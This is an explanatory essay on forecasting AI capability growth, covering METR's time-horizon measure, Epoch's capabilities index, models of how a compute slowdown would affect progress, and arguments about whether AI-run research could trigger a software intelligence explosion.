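# Projecting AI capability growth when compute slows and when AI systems build AI systems

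## What is projected and what drives it

Forecasters of artificial intelligence usually pick a measure of what AI systems can do, plot past systems against their release dates, fit a line, and extend it a few years. The trends now in use formed while the computing power going into AI grew very fast and people did nearly all the work of improving the systems. Growth in computing power could slow if chips, electricity or money run short, and AI systems already do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Forecasters disagree about how these changes would affect the trend, and much of the disagreement comes from what the trend measures and what drives it.

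Most projections use one of two measures, METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for potentially dangerous abilities, and Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

### Time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks that are all scored by a program and nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Others take minutes or hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and seven research-engineering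 problems take eight hours each.

The team then paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had no such timings and used researchers' estimates. AI agents attempted each task about eight times. Finally the team fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ( s × (log h − log t) )

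Here t is how long the task takes a human, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is four to six times shorter.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the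 rest. The human times used for comparison are those of people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Its o3 model, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. The paper, first published in March 2025, estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. A later revision put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

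METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) superseded that figure. It enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured before. The doubling time stayed at 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and only 89 days for models since 2024. At that last rate, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year.

Some of the apparent speed came from the new tasks. On the old suite, the doubling times for the same two recent periods were 165 and 109 days. The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. Errors in the human timings affect the slope much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those timings throughout the calculation and found that doubling times changed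 by less than 10%, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate is therefore more robust than the horizon estimates, as long as the set of tasks stays the same.

Even so, the speed-up since 2024 is probably real, because it also appears in measures that METR did not build. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four metrics and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time the first reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Programming and mathematics suit that training because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

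### Why the readings fail above 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR fits a curve to estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and for this it needs a good number of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. But only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

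In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* warned that few tasks remained beyond the newest models' reach. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, in February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that take humans more than eight hours. When an agent fails only a handful of tasks, one faulty task or one bad guess at how long a task takes humans can shift its estimated time horizon by hours. The estimate for the earlier Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval already as wide as 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

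For late 2026, then, the old suite gives only a lower bound. The same essay argues that, after ten more months of progress, agents are unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. METR has since rebuilt its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Judgment lags behind coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

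### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is poorly suited to tracking a long trend. Weak and very weak models both score near 0%, and strong and very strong models both score near 100%, so a benchmark distinguishes between models only when they score in the middle range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models now pass through this range quickly, so they stitch many benchmarks together.

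The statistical model behind the stitching assigns each AI model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses relates these numbers to scores, and the fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The stitching depends on overlap between benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 40% on an easy test and 0% on a hard one, a middling model scores 90% and 15%, and a new model scores 100% and 80%. Neither test alone shows how far apart the oldest and newest models are, but the middling model has an informative score on both, so it ties the two scales together.

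The ECI infers difficulty from the pattern of AI scores, so nobody has to time people on long tasks, and the index keeps working as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks. But an ECI of 160 has meaning only in comparison with other scores, whereas a three-hour time horizon refers to three hours of a person's work.

The highest score reported by November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, this was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Three weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at the top with 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

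Small gaps on this scale deserve little weight. Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so both scores moved by two or three points while the model names stayed the same. When Lee split the index by subject, Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.

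### The inputs

Five quantities drive these curves, and three of them depend on the same chips. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experimental compute (E) is the computing power a developer uses to test research ideas, outside the final training run. Inference compute for research (K) is the computing power it uses to run AI systems that do research. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can raise one of the three only by cutting another or cutting what it sells to customers.

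Research labour (L) is the work of thinking up, coding and interpreting experiments, whether people or AI systems do it. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of that labour. With an uplift of 2, a team of 500 gets as much done as 1,000 people would unaided. AI is already a significant part of L at the leading companies. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capability growth at Anthropic was roughly twice its earlier rate.

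All this research improves algorithmic efficiency (A), which determines how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, the developer needs half as much. Multiplying A by training compute (C) gives effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with some earlier year's methods.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations when A is 1. A year later, the developer has four times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute is 3 × 4 × 10²⁶, or 1.2 × 10²⁷, twelve times the year before. If compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year while A keeps tripling, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold. A would have to grow eightfold a year to restore twelvefold growth. Much of the disagreement about a compute slowdown is about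 whether AI-run research could make A grow that fast, and whether it could do so while E and K were also growing more slowly.

Multiplying C by A is a simplification because it treats an efficiency gain as worth the same at every model size. Some new methods may help, or be discovered, only in very large training runs. If that is true of many methods, slower growth in C will also slow growth in A.

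### The research equation

Forecasters who want to know how A responds to research effort usually borrow an equation from the economics of growth. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, to explain why the number of scientists and engineers in rich countries had risen so much without a matching rise in the growth of productivity. With A as algorithmic efficiency it reads:

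dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (research effort)^λ

The left side is how fast A improves. Research effort combines labour and experimental compute. How far one can substitute for the other is a separate and much-disputed question.

The exponent λ accounts for people duplicating one another's work. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but brings only 41% more progress if λ is 0.5, because teams chase the same ideas or get in each other's way. Economists call λ an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed.

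The exponent β stands for ideas getting harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ / A^β

If β is zero, constant research effort yields constant percentage growth forever. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same effort, so effort must keep increasing to maintain the growth rate. The growth rate holds steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, it is 1.5, so each doubling of effort eventually produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency.

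While people do the research, effort depends on hiring and budgets. Once AI systems do it, effort depends on A as well, and the equation feeds back into itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: a higher ECI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again. The simplest version assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that effort rises in proportion to A, and that experiments never hold anything up. Replacing effort with A then gives:

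dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ)

That exponent determines the shape of the curve. If it is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising on its own. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls even though A still improves. This simple version is weakest at Davidson's middle stage, from labour to total effort, because more labour may help little if experiments have to wait for chips.

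### Four shapes of growth

The table starts four quantities at 1 and follows them for five years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential, not singular | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, here 100%. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate keeps rising. In the fourth column it goes from 100% in the first year to 500% in the fifth, yet the quantity is finite at every date. Singular growth is the extreme kind of super-exponential growth. In the last column the first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five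 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so a model with a singularity must stop being true before the singularity's date, because some limit it leaves out takes hold.

The last column is also the slowest for three years, and only catches up with the linear one in the fourth. Early data can therefore be very misleading about which shape growth is following. METR tested several shapes on the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which is the shape in the last column. It also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because the data showed no slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. The faster doubling since 2024 reopens the question. It could be a single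 shift to a steeper exponential, a temporary burst, or the start of super-exponential growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 estimates, expects a temporary burst, with the pace falling back in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on the metric, since a tenfold longer time horizon is not always the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

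Forecasters disagree about how AI capability will grow. Some think capability growth follows compute growth, so it will slow when compute growth does. Others expect AI-run research to speed up capability growth even if the stock of chips stops growing, because better systems will do more of the work of developing even better ones. A third group agrees that AI will speed up research but expects the gain to be limited, since experiments still need chips and time and each new idea is harder to find than the last.

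## The view that capability growth follows compute growth

The time horizon of the best AI agents and the computing power behind them both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that compute growth caused the horizon growth and that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Becker works at METR and helped write the paper that introduced the time horizon.

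Halving a growth rate here means halving the slope on a logarithmic chart, so fourfold growth a year becomes twofold. Compute growth could slow because larger investments need facilities that take longer to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five.

Whitfill and colleagues think a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training compute, because that progress comes from experiments, which run on chips. They therefore estimate that cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would reduce horizon growth by half. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, not much slower than compute itself. If it kept that pace regardless of compute, the same cut would reduce horizon growth by only about a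 quarter.

### Deriving the result

The derivation starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon, h, depend on effective compute alone:

h = F(A × C)

A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. At this stage F could be almost any smooth function.

Now write g for a growth rate, so that g_C is the growth rate of training compute. Since h depends only on the product of A and C, a 1% improvement in algorithms lengthens the horizon exactly as much as 1% more training compute does. Call the size of that effect γ. It is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, and it gives:

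g_h = γ × (g_C + g_A)

The second is the research equation, except that Whitfill and colleagues leave out labour and make experimental compute (E) the only research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Those who assume that capability growth follows compute growth argue that chips, rather than researchers, are plausibly the main bottleneck, and that the assumption keeps the relationship between compute and the horizon simple.

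With experimental compute growing steadily, the growth rate of A settles where the extra compute just offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. That happens when λ × g_E = β × g_A, or:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

In the long run, the growth rate of experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth with a half-life of months when compute grows at its recent pace, and somewhat longer in a slowdown. For example, if λ is 0.6 and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithmic progress would take about a year to fall halfway to its new rate. Their forecasts omit this lag, so they place the slowdown in algorithmic progress slightly too early.

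Putting the last result into the equation for the horizon gives:

g_h = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

Training and experimental compute together make up a developer's research and development (R&D) compute. If each keeps a constant share of the total, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes:

g_h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_(C+E)

Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if everything multiplying g_(C+E) stays constant. The exponents λ and β are constants by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because both growth rates were roughly constant over that period, and so was their ratio. A constant γ makes F a power law, h ∝ (A × C)^γ, which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. If F remains a power law, the proportionality holds for any future rate of compute growth.

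A forecaster can then ignore the separate values of γ, λ and β and use only their combined effect in the past:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, METR's original doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. It takes 3.4 doublings to go from a horizon of 16 hours, the limit of what METR's older tasks could reliably measure, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is about 24 months at the old pace and 47 at the new one. If compute stopped growing, researchers would still run experiments and A would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year, and the growth rate of the horizon would gradually fall towards zero.

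### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, AI models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Families with different algorithms should have lines of the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, which its developer trained in much the same way.

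They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and they ask readers to give those measurements less weight. They inferred the other models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They left the smallest Qwen model out of the GPQA benchmark because the next size up already scored close to chance.

This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The team fitted a single slope to all of them but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained most of the variation that remained after accounting for starting levels, with an R² of 0.906. R² would be 1 only if every family and benchmark had exactly the same slope and every point sat on its line.

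The points did level off at the top, where the largest models had shorter horizons than a straight line would give. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, so all the extra compute went into making the model bigger. The developers of the models on METR's chart probably increased data and parameters together, which uses compute more efficiently.

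To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a formula from earlier research on the Chinchilla model to calculate how well each model should predict text, given its size and training data. They then replaced each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that would have achieved the same result with the best split between size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949. The fitted γ was about 0.454, so with unchanged methods, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as long.

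That value also fits the historical trend reasonably well. Ho and Whitfill had earlier estimated returns to research, λ/β, of about 0.95 at OpenAI. With both numbers, γ × (1 + λ/β) comes to 0.89, so a 1% rise in R&D compute would eventually lengthen the horizon by about 0.9%. In OpenAI's record, R&D compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The agreement is only rough support, because the inputs are so uncertain. The estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, which also depends on γ, has a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

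### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the result into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI, the company with the most available data on both compute and time horizons. They reconstructed its R&D compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, excluding the compute used to serve customers. To convert dollars into arithmetic operations, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them.

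The projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps increasing at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028 and then slows.

The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. It delays a one-week horizon by about two years. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

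The delays differ because compute growth slows at a fixed date. Any horizon that AI agents reach before that date is not delayed, but every later doubling takes longer than it would have without the slowdown. Longer tasks need more doublings after that date. Higher reliability does too, because an agent's 80% horizon starts out shorter and must double more times to reach the same task length.

The table shows the effect in a simplified case. An agent starts with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, and both double every seven months. After a year, compute growth halves, so the doubling time becomes 14 months. The entries are in months from the start.

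| Horizon reached | 50%, no slowdown | 50%, with slowdown | 80%, no slowdown | 80%, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 9 | 9 | 26 | 39 |
| One month (167 hours) | 24 | 35 | 40 | 68 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 49 | 86 | 65 | 118 |

The one-month horizon is delayed by about a year at 50% reliability and by more than two years at 80%. The delays in the OpenAI projection are longer, which suggests that its horizon growth falls well below half the old rate after 2028, perhaps to around a third.

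When growth is slower, the same measurement error also shifts a forecast date further. The 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered amounts to 1.2 doublings. It moves the date by about eight months when the horizon doubles every seven months, and by 17 months when it doubles every 14. An error in the growth rate matters more over long periods, as Kwa and colleagues pointed out, because it adds up with every doubling.

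Whitfill and colleagues call the OpenAI scenario mainly illustrative and released a web tool for trying others. Users enter a path for future compute, in operations or 2025 dollars, and the tool converts it into a path for the time horizon.

### Objections and replies

The most important objection is that the model rules out, by assumption, a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, with no growth in hardware. Experimental compute is the only input to the research equation, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would not change A. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer their forecasts on the condition that compute is the bottleneck, or for the period before such an explosion begins.

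The projection depends on how long that period lasts. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The slowdown in OpenAI's projection starts in about 2028, when even the old trend would have taken horizons past that point. So the projection relies on the model in the years when the model's central assumption is most doubtful. Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth only somewhat, because developers would respond by investing more in algorithms. In the model, that investment helps only if it buys more compute for experiments.

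In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues test what happens when research also needs labour. Their model lets extra labour partly make up for missing experimental compute, and it gives labour about two-thirds of the weight, based on Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues add that a company short of money for chips would probably also hire more slowly, in which case the fall would return to 50%.

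This is a good reply as long as people do the research. The answer changes so little only because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, so labour contributes little to growth even though it has most of the weight in the formula. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year, its growth then halved, and research labour began to grow fourfold a year, as it might if AI systems supplied it. By the same formula, horizon growth would fall by only about 15%.

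A critic can also object that the whole argument rests on a correlation between two smooth trends. Staff, revenue and many other things also rose steadily at AI companies between 2018 and 2025, and any of them would correlate with the time horizon about as well as compute does. Compute growth also never slowed for long enough to show what effect a slowdown would have.

Whitfill and colleagues' partial answer is the Llama and Qwen test, which varies training compute while holding algorithms fixed. The test makes it quite believable that training compute has a real causal effect on the horizon, although they don't regard results from two model families as decisive. But it can't show what makes algorithms improve, because it holds them fixed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that any other theory with a constant γ would pass the same test. The evidence therefore supports the direct effect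 of a compute slowdown, which would cut horizon growth by about a quarter if compute growth halved. The further cut of about a quarter depends on the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

The shape of F is uncertain too. The levelling off among the largest models could mean that γ falls as compute rises, so that each doubling of compute produces a smaller gain. In another appendix, Whitfill and colleagues fit a curve that allows for this. It matches the 30 points slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and γ falls along it. The delay to a one-week horizon then grows from two years to seven, because agents need more and more compute for each gain just as compute becomes scarcer. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their main delays are a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if they increase.

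Returns to effective compute might increase. Kwa and colleagues observe that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, meaning it could complete tasks however long they take people. A power law gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of effective compute, so if such systems are possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than a power law predicts.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes one way that AI time horizons could lengthen quickly without a matching increase in compute. An hour of debugging is very hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project splits fairly naturally into smaller jobs. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would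 fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Still, it could work for many software projects.

Relying on OpenAI's data causes a different problem, because its spending plans are not a forecast for the whole industry. The longest horizon METR had measured at the start of 2026 was an Anthropic model's. If OpenAI slowed down and a competitor didn't, the competitor's models would set the trend.

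The model also assumes that training and experimental compute keep constant shares of the total. Another appendix shows that the error from dropping this assumption is small if the two grow at similar rates or their shares are proportional to their returns. Whitfill and colleagues find both conditions plausible. But elsewhere they assume that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute goes to training, while the second condition would require about half if λ/β is 0.95. The approximation therefore depends on the two kinds of compute growing at similar rates.

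A company facing a slowdown might change how it divides its R&D compute. By the model's numbers, raising training from a tenth to half of R&D compute would multiply C by five and cut E by 44%. Once algorithmic progress had adjusted, the horizon would be about 1.6 times as long as it would otherwise have been. That gain would take roughly five months at the old pace, and the company could make this change only once.

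### Progress since November 2025

Compute growth in OpenAI's projection doesn't slow until about 2028, so we can't tell from the past year whether a slowdown has the effect Whitfill and colleagues expect. But the past year does test their starting point, because with compute growing as before, the horizon should have kept doubling about every seven months.

AI time horizons grew faster in early 2026 than Cotra had forecast. In January, Cotra calculated that the longest 50% time horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year if the long-run trend held, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. By March, Cotra guessed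 that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could still be measured.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar pattern in separate tests, which measure time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since significantly outperformed that trend.

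These results weaken the argument for a constant γ, which relied on the horizon having grown at a constant rate. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a drop in METR's doubling time from 196 days to the 89 days seen since 2024 would have required growth in R&D compute to rise from fourfold to about twentyfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues' reconstruction of OpenAI's compute up to 2025 shows no such jump.

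Something other than the total amount of R&D compute must have contributed. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate, since they gave developers a new way to turn compute into longer horizons. These models also use more compute while answering, which the equation h = F(A × C) leaves out. If the change was a one-off gain, horizon growth may return to its old relationship with compute. If it permanently raised γ, a compute slowdown would still reduce growth in proportion, but from a much faster pace. Halving the growth rate would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to 178 days, which is still slightly faster than the 2019–2025 trend. Going from 16 to 167 hours would then take about 20 months instead of 47. In that case, the projected date of 2033 would be far too late, even if horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

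The easy stretch below 30 minutes that Fithian identified probably doesn't explain the speed-up. OpenAI's o1 already had a horizon of 39 minutes in late 2024, so most of the recent gains came above 30 minutes, where progress is harder.

Progress on ordinary work may have been slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from models' ECI scores, with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart suggests.

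Four months is a short time to judge a growth rate, and a fixed gap between test tasks and real work would not change the proportionality between compute growth and capability growth. But it would make a large difference to the projected dates, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the original pace. If horizons on real work are that far behind, most of the doublings needed to reach month-long projects are still to come, and a compute slowdown would delay that milestone more on real work than on METR's tests.

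## The view that AI-run research can steepen growth without more compute

Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of their main forecast, but other forecasters make it central to theirs. If AI systems supply that labour, each improvement in AI also adds to the labour available to find the next one. Capability growth could then get steeper even without additional chips.

### Good's argument

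The idea dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument shows that machine design could feed back on itself, but not that progress would keep getting faster. A savings account is also a feedback loop, because interest earns interest, but at a fixed rate it grows by the same percentage each year. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats AI as one of many such loops and examines when they accelerate. For AI, the answer depends largely on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good didn't estimate.

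Later predictions varied widely. According to Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013 allowed for anything from seconds to years, and Nick Bostrom in 2014 thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks.

More recent work applies the research equation and tries to measure its exponents. Eth and Davidson (2025) used it in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to ask whether progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden then simulated how far and how fast it would go. Chan, Winter and colleagues updated the case in September 2026 with *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson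 are also among them, so the three works are not independent.

All three concentrate on software, which here means everything that improves AI apart from more or better chips: algorithms, training data, and the tools built around a model. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also describes loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. Those loops are slower because factories take years to build, while a developer can use a better AI model for research almost as soon as it exists.

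### The growth rate when AI does the research

Eth and Davidson explain the software loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the compute that an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so each halving takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps doubling.

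If each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second halving takes 1.5 months, the third takes about 1.1, and infinitely many fit into eight months in the model. Halvings speed up whenever the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the workforce doubles with each halving.

The research equation gives the same result in a more general form. When AI does all the research, the amount of labour (L) depends on the compute spent on running AI researchers (K) and on how much work each unit of that compute yields. If the second quantity rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A), then:

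L ∝ K × A

With experimental compute fixed, labour is the only research input that can grow. Putting K × A into the research equation as the research effort gives:

growth rate of A ∝ K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Doubling K once multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If K then stays fixed, any further change in the growth rate must come from A. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises over time if λ is larger than β. In the toy model, λ is 1 because researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and β is about 1.6 in the version where growth slows down and 0.6 in the version where it speeds up.

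The table shows what this means if the first doubling of A takes 12 months. All the entries are in months.

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| −0.2 | 12 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 242 |

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. When λ − β is 0.2, that factor is 0.87, and A reaches infinity in the model after about 93 months. When λ − β is −0.2, the factor is 1.15, and A still grows about a thousandfold in twenty years.

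After three years, A has grown about 12-fold on the fastest path, 8-fold on the middle one and 6-fold on the slowest, so the three paths are still fairly close.

The returns to research, λ/β, determine whether the loop speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Eth and Davidson give an example with returns of 3 in which each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Their calculation ignores duplicated effort, so it implicitly sets λ to 1. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.1, the returns would still be 3, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last.

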